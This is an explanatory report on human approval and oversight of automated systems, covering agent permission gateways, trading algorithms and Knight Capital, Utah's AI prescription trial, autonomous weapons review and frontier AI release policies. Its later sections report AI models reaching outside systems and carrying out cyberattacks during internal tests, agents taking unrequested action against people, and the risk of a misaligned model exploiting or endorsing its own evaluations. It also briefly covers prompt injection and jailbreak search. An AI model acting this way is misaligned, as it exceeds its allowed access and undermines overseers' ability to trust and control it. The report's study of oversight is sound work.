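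That example shows a weakness in the April guidance, which doesn't count software as a model if it follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory. A program that pays every claim under 50 dollars would therefore be excluded, however much money it moved, whereas an examiner using the November framework would look at the payments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider whether an action is reversible, how much money it affects and what permissions the system has. The framework also distinguishes approval before an output or action takes effect from active monitoring by someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A bank can choose between them based on consequences, reversibility, volume and the system's autonomy. It might therefore monitor the 600 refunds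 an hour and require approval for the five deletions a day.

But the framework doesn't bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A bank that wants to know what an examiner may ask would still be wise to read it.

### Permissions for reading, proposing and acting

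Engineers can build these distinctions into the software that surrounds an agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, so every limit has to work whatever the model does.

Each of the agent's tools belongs to a tier, and its permissions depend on where the agent uses it:

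| Tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Approval first |
| Delete | Approval first | Approval first | Forbidden |

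An agent can restart a test service without approval because a mistake there does little harm. In production, the same command needs approval, and the agent cannot delete anything even with approval. It has to propose the deletion as a pull request instead. These rules are reliable only if the environments are kept separate. If developers have copied real customer records into the development system, an agent that works there without approval can leak them.

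How dangerous a tool is depends on how it is used. Reducing a service from ten running copies to eight is routine, but reducing it to zero switches it off. In Narasimha's design, a program called a gateway therefore sits between the agent and its tools and checks the details of every request. The server that controls the system runs a second check, which rejects forbidden changes even if an attacker gets around the gateway. The payment company could write similar rules for refunds, with up to 50 dollars paid automatically, anything above that up to 250 dollars referred to a person, and the rest refused.

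Reading also carries some risk, because it exposes the agent to prompt injection. Narasimha advises against letting one session combine untrusted material, access to sensitive data and a connection to the outside world unless a person approves. An agent that reads customers' complaints and can look up bank details should not be able to send email.

### Approvals for one exact action

When a request needs approval, the gateway in Narasimha's design holds it and shows a person the requester, the reason, the exact details, and a preview of the effect. Approval covers only that request and expires after a time.

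Suppose the agent asks to pay 180 dollars to the holder of claim 7731. The gateway computes a hash of the tool's name and all the details of the request, then stores the approval with that hash and an expiry time. It recomputes the hash before letting the payment through. If the agent has changed the amount to 1,800 dollars or substituted another account, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the payment. The approval expires because an action's effects can change with circumstances. Restarting a server may be harmless at 3 p.m. but cut off thousands of customers at 6 p.m.

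The hash leaves two gaps. First, if the agent sends the identical request twice before the approval expires, both copies match and the customer gets 180 dollars twice, so the gateway should cancel each approval after its first use. Second, a request such as "release the latest version" can stay the same while the software changes, so the request should identify the package by the package's own hash.

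For actions that don't need approval, Narasimha proposes budgets and circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically after repeated failures or refusals, or when its changes don't improve the problem it was meant to fix. A budget can limit a loss before anyone notices the fault. The refund agent normally pays $24,000 an hour, so the company might cap it at $30,000. The cap would stop the agent if it suddenly paid ten times too much, but not if it paid 1% of its refunds to the wrong people, because the total would look normal.

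The design also includes a stop control, which staff should rehearse using. It withdraws the agent's credentials, ends its sessions and cuts its network connections. Since the agent can reach its tools only through the gateway, this stops it from acting even if its program keeps running. Stopping the agent may not produce the safe state Article 14 requires, because a half-finished job stays that way until somebody completes or reverses it.

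Narasimha, an independent researcher, reports no measurements of how many attacks the design stops or how much it slows an agent down. The design also cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. It leaves that judgment to people, which risks approval fatigue.

The "propose" tier depends most on those people, because it lets an agent open pull requests for production automatically on the assumption that a person reviews and merges each one. If approval from Copilot or Claude meets the review requirement, and every merge is deployed automatically, the agent can change the live system even though it only has permission to propose changes. The company should therefore set permissions for the whole chain from request to release, much as the Commission's draft calls for linked agents to be assessed together.

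## Sign-off for systems that act in markets, medicine and war

Unlike the payment company, which can choose how many refunds its staff read, a trading firm cannot have people review each order, because the price would move before anyone had read it. A warship's crew may have only seconds to fire at an incoming missile. Doctors have time to read a prescription renewal, but there are too few of them to see every patient promptly. People in all three fields therefore increasingly sign off on a system and its limits instead of each action.

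### Who authorises a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm decides by itself whether, when and at what price to send an order to a market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by the firm's senior management to authorise each new algorithm, and each substantial update, before the firm uses it. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU, and the FCA reproduces the text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

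The firm needs a clear method for developing and testing algorithms, and must test them away from the live market. The tests should show that the algorithm won't behave in unintended ways or add to disorder when markets are under stress. The firm then starts the algorithm within preset limits on how many securities it trades, how large its orders are and how many markets it reaches.

Once trading starts, software checks every order and blocks those with an implausible price or an excessive value. It also counts how often a strategy has run and, at a preset number, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.

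Every year the firm must review its algorithms and its approval procedure, and test whether its systems can withstand a surge in orders. Its risk managers write a validation report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies listed in it.

The firm must also have "kill functionality", which lets it cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at once. For this to work, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought 100 million dollars of shares by mistake still owns them and has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

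In the United States, a broker's chief executive signs off on the controls around trading algorithms. The market access rule of 2010 applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. These brokers must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Every year, they must review the controls and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

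The EU signature makes it easier to find out who approved a particular algorithm. The American signature also covers failures that don't involve what anyone would call a new algorithm, such as a faulty installation, but it helps only if the yearly review includes checks for them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital had such a failure on 1 August 2012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed in a public order. Knight had written new code for SMARS, its automatic order router, to let the firm take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The new code replaced an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. It also reused the marker in each order, called a flag, that had once switched on the old function.

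In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* recounts that no other technician checked. When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag as an instruction to start the old function. That function relied on a counter to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program years earlier without retesting the function, so the server kept buying and selling.

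While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, an average of almost 1,500 a second. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. The losses reached 460 million dollars and almost bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates (2013).

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, employees tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started the old function too. Rolling back is the standard remedy for a bad release, but here it made things worse because staff had misjudged which version was at fault.

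WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the SEC faulted Knight for, among other things, not requiring a second technician to review new installations and lacking controls to halt a system that behaved abnormally. The second technician's review wouldn't have required much judgement, because a script that hashed the code on each of the eight servers would have identified the eighth as different within seconds. An approval board would probably have discussed the new code and not the eighth server, so Knight is a better argument for automated checks and a working stop control than for such a board.

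The chief executive's certification didn't help. Advisor.ca reports that Knight's yearly assessment focused on listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, and paid too little attention to risks such as a router malfunction. The 2012 certification also didn't state that the controls complied with the market access rule. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars, under 3% of its loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The company stood to lose far more from a bad release than any regulator would have fined it, yet it didn't compare its eight servers. This is some evidence against relying on liability alone to make firms check.

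### AI agents that trade

Financial supervisors have begun to consider trading systems that choose their own methods. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed several risks of AI agents, among them that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take actions that are hard to trace afterwards.

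The existing rules cover much of this, since an order limit works the same way whatever produced the order. Testing an agent built on a language model is harder than testing a conventional algorithm, which a firm can run on last year's prices and expect to respond the same way tomorrow. The agent may respond differently to a news story it hasn't seen before, and it may change when its supplier updates the model. A trading firm would be wise to treat every model update as substantial, so that the designated person has to authorise it. Order limits don't address the Bank of England's first worry, because a hundred firms can each stay within their limits while all selling at once.

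### When medical software needs the FDA's approval

In American medicine, the law first asks whether software informs a clinician or is itself a medical device. Congress drew this line in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now applies it. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also discusses:

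- It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

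A program that suggests a blood pressure drug, and shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, can meet all four criteria. A program that looks for strokes on a brain scan can't, because it analyses an image. Device makers generally need FDA authorisation unless the device is a low-risk type, though a predetermined change control plan can cover later updates.

The fourth criterion gives human review more legal weight than the EU does. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a ranking tool stays high-risk however carefully people check its output. In the United States, designing software so that a doctor can check it helps exempt it from device regulation. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, and a busy doctor may still accept every suggestion without reading it. The experiments on permission prompts and coding agents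 suggest that many would.

The FDA loosened its approach on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had classed software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, and critics had accused the agency of adding conditions that the law arguably didn't contain (Covington, 2026). Under the new guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, National Law Review, 2026). This makes sense where only one treatment is appropriate, since a list would have to be padded with bad options. But a doctor choosing from a list must at least compare the options, whereas a doctor given a single recommendation only has to approve it. The FDA made the revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the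 (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

The exemption covers software for professionals. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, explains that software for patients or caregivers generally counts as a device. A service that deals directly with patients therefore raises a federal question that a state can't settle by relaxing its own rules.

### Utah's prescription trial

Around the turn of 2026, Utah began a trial of an AI system, run by the company Doctronic, that can renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. It can't start a patient on a new drug. The trial excludes painkillers, ADHD medication and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The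 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the company relief from some of the state's rules.

*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes how patients confirm that they are in Utah and upload selfies and photo ID. A chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history. The system also checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If everything is in order, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

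Human review decreases in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and the company sends the state a monthly report. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. A third phase follows, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor throughout. From the second phase on, the system acts rather than recommends, because a patient may have taken the drug for days before a doctor reviews the renewal.

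Accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. Axios, Becker's and IT Brief UK describe it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. With ten classes, that would mean 2,500 reviews before the system acted on its own in every class, and rarely used classes might stay under review throughout the trial. If the figure instead means 250 patients in total, doctors might see only a few cases for some drugs.

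Neither number is large enough to detect rare harm. If 250 reviews turned up no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83. After 1,250 reviews with none, it could still be about one in 400. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would issue about 250 dangerous renewals.

Before the launch, Doctronic's own data showed its system agreeing with doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the trial, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Without review, then, six or seven of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy against a doctor's judgement.

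A disagreement between a physician and the AI system isn't necessarily an error by the system. Some doctors want a blood test before they renew a drug and others don't. If two doctors working separately also disagreed on 9% of renewals, the system would be about as good as a second doctor, but the published figures don't include that comparison. The figures may also overstate the system's performance, because the physicians work for Doctronic and saw the system's recommendation when they made their own judgement. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

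Physician groups objected from the start, and Fortune (2026) reported their warnings that the programme puts patients at risk. Two of the concerns, according to Becker's, are that people with addictions might manipulate the system to obtain drugs and that it might miss a drug interaction or a subtle sign of illness that a doctor would notice. The trial's list of drugs reduces the first risk more than the second. A patient with failing kidneys may feel well and answer every question honestly, and nothing in the answers would lead the chatbot to refuse.

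A patient's health record might reveal the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the record for the trial, and compared this requirement with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since an urgent care doctor may not have the record either. But the doctor can look at the patient, and each mistake the doctor makes affects one patient, while a gap in the chatbot's questions affects everyone who uses it.

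Supporters point out that patients can also be harmed if they can't get a renewal, because they may stop taking a drug they need. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", so an injured patient would have somebody to claim against. Oskowitz hopes to extend the system to ordering tests and analysing the results. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that it could do those tasks well, because in a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

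### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US military requires its highest level of sign-off for some weapons that choose their own targets. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

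The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's reliability has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits and can deactivate it, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group's job was to "put the paper package together" and that senior leaders made the decision.

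The weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change beyond what the officials approved.

Many weapons are exempt from the review, including cyber weapons and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group of targets but not a whole type, so a missile set to attack the six tanks on a certain road is exempt, while one set to attack any tank of a given model needs the review. Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, arrives in 83 seconds. If twenty came at once, a crew that had to approve each shot would have about four seconds for each.

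The exemption for selected targets deserves more scrutiny. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the targets, even if software finds, ranks and presents them. An operator who accepts sixty suggestions an hour is much like a developer at a permission prompt, and no senior official has had to consider whether the operator's selection is meaningful. The programme that wants the weapon also documents its own exemption. It can ask the working group for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to.

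### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding to send an autonomous weapon to a certain area for a certain time.

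The directive requires the weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek further operator input before continuing. A drone that loses radio contact should therefore stop attacking when its time runs out. This kind of stop has to be correct before launch, because nobody can correct it afterwards.

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive inadequate to address the dangers of autonomous weapons. It objects that key terms are ambiguous and that the Pentagon can waive the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can grant a waiver in cases of urgent military need, when people are also most likely to skimp on testing. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision, which added a flowchart and the working group, was meant to give commanders and project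 managers "a green light".

Defenders accept that the directive permits such weapons and argue that the review is the safeguard. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous". Lawfare adds that many people inside and outside the department had wrongly believed the directive was a ban. A clear procedure could therefore increase both the number of autonomous weapons and how well they are tested.

Outsiders can't easily judge how rigorous the senior review is in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The FDA and the SEC publish enough about individual cases for others to learn from them, but nothing comparable exists for the senior review.

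Human soldiers also make fatal mistakes about who is an enemy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former member of a US Army Ranger platoon that fought in Afghanistan in 2009, still argues for human judgement. Comparing soldiers' and machines' error rates would help with this dispute but wouldn't end it, because some critics object to a machine deciding to kill even if it makes fewer mistakes.

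### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI in national security, but also for reliable, controllable systems and accountable commanders. The update was due by 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules.

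A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would protect service members if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

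Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would make the review process a legal requirement and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also create a store of data on failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the office that would check the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to apply the stricter requirements.

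The number of weapons to review is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November memo is meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot drones down (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Three senior officials can study a few new weapons a year. If cheap drones receive new software every month, the decision on whether a change is "substantial" will matter more than the review, and someone much more junior will usually make it.

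### Limits that leave time to stop

| | Signed before use | Checked during use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms in the EU | A designated person authorises each algorithm and each substantial update | Software checks every order; staff monitor alerts | Staff with access to the kill function |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | The state and the company agree on the drugs and the stages of review | Doctors review cases, at first beforehand and later afterwards | Pharmacists and doctors, for single renewals; the company or the state, for the service |
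| Autonomous weapons in the US | Three senior officials approve development, and three approve fielding | Operators supervise where they can; the military monitors for changes that need new tests | Operators, while they have contact with the weapon |

In each field, people approve the system and its limits and keep the power to stop it. The limits and the power to stop the system depend on each other, because the limits determine how much harm it can do before anyone stops it. Suppose a trading firm will accept a loss of 2 million dollars from a fault, and its staff need four minutes to notice an alert, decide that it is real and cancel the orders. The designated person should then approve only limits that keep losses below 500,000 dollars a minute, which is about a twentieth of the rate at which Knight's router lost money.

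The same reasoning applies where the harm isn't financial. A wrong prescription renewal can go unnoticed until the patient next needs one, so limiting renewals to 30 days instead of 90 cuts the exposure by two-thirds but triples the number of requests. An operator can't stop a weapon that is out of radio contact, so the limits on time and area have to replace the stop control.

Who holds that power also matters. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then directed agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment during an operation. It also means that a supplier that discovers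 a dangerous fault in its model can warn the military, but must leave the decision to stop to the commanders using it.

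## Deciding to release a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a bank, a hospital and an army may all use the same one. Its developer makes the first deployment decision, before any customer signs off on using it. California, New York and the EU regulate these developers, but none requires an official to approve a model before release. The developer itself tests the model, describes the risks and approves the release, sometimes after its staff have used the model for months.

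### Who approves a release at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, covers four dangers: a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, help a well-funded team design new ones, sabotage the work it is trusted with, or automate research to the point that progress becomes hard to control.

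Anthropic's experts test for these dangers and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then approve the report and decide what to release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

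The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This argument deserves the extra check because every developer can use it. If five companies with similar models each reason that theirs adds little to the risk from the other four, all five will release their models.

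Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with every model, but a newly released model that is significantly more capable than those already covered needs its own published analysis. Anthropic wrote one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, titled *Alignment Risk Update*.

Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to a board member. Someone who thinks Anthropic followed the policy but made the wrong decision has no formal appeal. But at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. The Trust can also demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs its consent to choose the reviewers.

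At OpenAI, different people recommend and approve the release of a model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that a board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

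eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was preparing a new version of that framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model only after the appropriate governance body finds the argument adequate. The framework doesn't name an officer who decides, though an earlier version gave the company's AGI Safety Council as an example of a governance body.

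| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Risk Report | Capabilities report and safeguards report | Safety case |
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the report | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified by role |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | A corporate governance body |
| Who else has a say | Board and Trust, if the case rests on marginal risk | A board committee, which can delay a release | Not specified by role |

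Of the three policies, Anthropic's makes it easiest to tell afterwards who was responsible for the decision, while OpenAI's gives a standing group a formal say beforehand. Under all three, every approver comes from the company that developed the model, and none gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

The policies also constrain approvers less than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, its most demanding standards have been recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be right, but the change replaces a fixed limit with a judgement by people who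 also have to worry about competitors.

Anthropic kept the freedom to pause releases and has used it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The pause is voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it wants.

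### The parts of the assessment that AI performs

AI has taken over much of the work of attacking a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model give help it should refuse, and hundreds of people have taken part. It also built an automated system to search for jailbreaks that get past its filters against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system's results with the outsiders' from April to September 2026. In October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding everything the participants had collectively found. Anthropic designed and graded the test itself, but the result is believable because a program can try far more variations than a person can.

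Models also grade the results. Anthropic publishes documents called system cards with its new models. In the behavioural tests they describe, one model tries to tempt the tested model into misbehaving and another scores the transcripts. People could not read all the transcripts. If there were 5,000 and each took five minutes, one person would need more than 400 hours.

If staff read only the transcripts that the grader flags, they will not find the dangerous ones it misses. Suppose it flags 100 of the 5,000 and misses 15 that show something dangerous. Staff who also read 100 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one of the 15. For a 95% chance they would have to read nearly 900, which takes about 75 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time for a decision of this size, but a company in a hurry may not spend it.

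A model can also work on its own tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could exploit this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model may well spot a weak argument that tired colleagues have missed, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that the assessment is sound, because a model hiding misaligned goals would also agree.

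Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems can do most of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. For now, human experts conduct the assessment and draft the report under the policy, and people still examine some of the raw material. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of this training has resumed under a new classifier, while some high-risk environments stay paused until someone reviews them by hand.

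### Reports that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

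New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble the Californian law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The Office can ask questions, but developers do not need its approval.

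| | Official approval before release | Report on the model | Named signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Published by the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Published by the time of release | No |
| EU code of practice | No, though the European Commission can restrict or recall a model afterwards | Sent to the AI Office, normally by the time of release | No, but the developer must assign responsibility for managing the risks |

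Governments have mostly relied on agreements with AI companies to test models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements, but the agreements gave it no veto. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests leading models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

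GovAI notes that these laws grew out of the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI now publishes a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that maps its practices onto the laws. It has sections on model reports, on who is responsible for which risk, and on how the company approves changes to the framework. California's approach has the benefit of making a company's promises enforceable. It also encourages vague promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties. The AI Act's fines for such models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

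None of the three has the kind of signature that Sarbanes-Oxley requires from chief executives. An official would have to check the company's own policy to find out who had vouched for a particular model.

### Models that work before anyone releases them

SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to somebody else, so the developer's own employees can use a new model without a public report. Large developers must still assess the risks from internal use and send California summaries of those assessments, by default every three months.

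Some models never reach a release decision. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that staff used the model heavily to write software and automate engineering. An agent that writes a company's code, including the code that trains and tests the next model, has more opportunity to do lasting damage than a public chatbot.

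Anthropic reviews such models before internal use, but the public learns of them later. Its report of 14 August covered models in use on 15 July, and the next is due within six months. A model that staff began using on 16 July might therefore first appear in a report in mid-February, seven months later. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, however long the model has been in use.

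The tests themselves can do harm. SC Media mentions three Anthropic models that carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. OpenAI tightened its network access controls after its own incident and paused the largest training run of its kind that it had planned. In August, UK AISI reported that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unrequested action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, and added monitoring during the runs before resuming most of its work. An evaluation meant to inform the release decision can therefore need its own approval step.

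Safeguards on the public product may also be missing from other routes to the model. Anthropic introduced its filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on about 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models. The February 2026 Risk Report missed this gap, so whoever approved the report relied on a wrong description of the safeguards. A planted test would have exposed the gap in an afternoon, by taking one request that the filters should block and sending it through every route people use to reach the model.

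### METR's check on the August report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, conducted the best test so far of a developer's own sign-off. It examined whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's policy.

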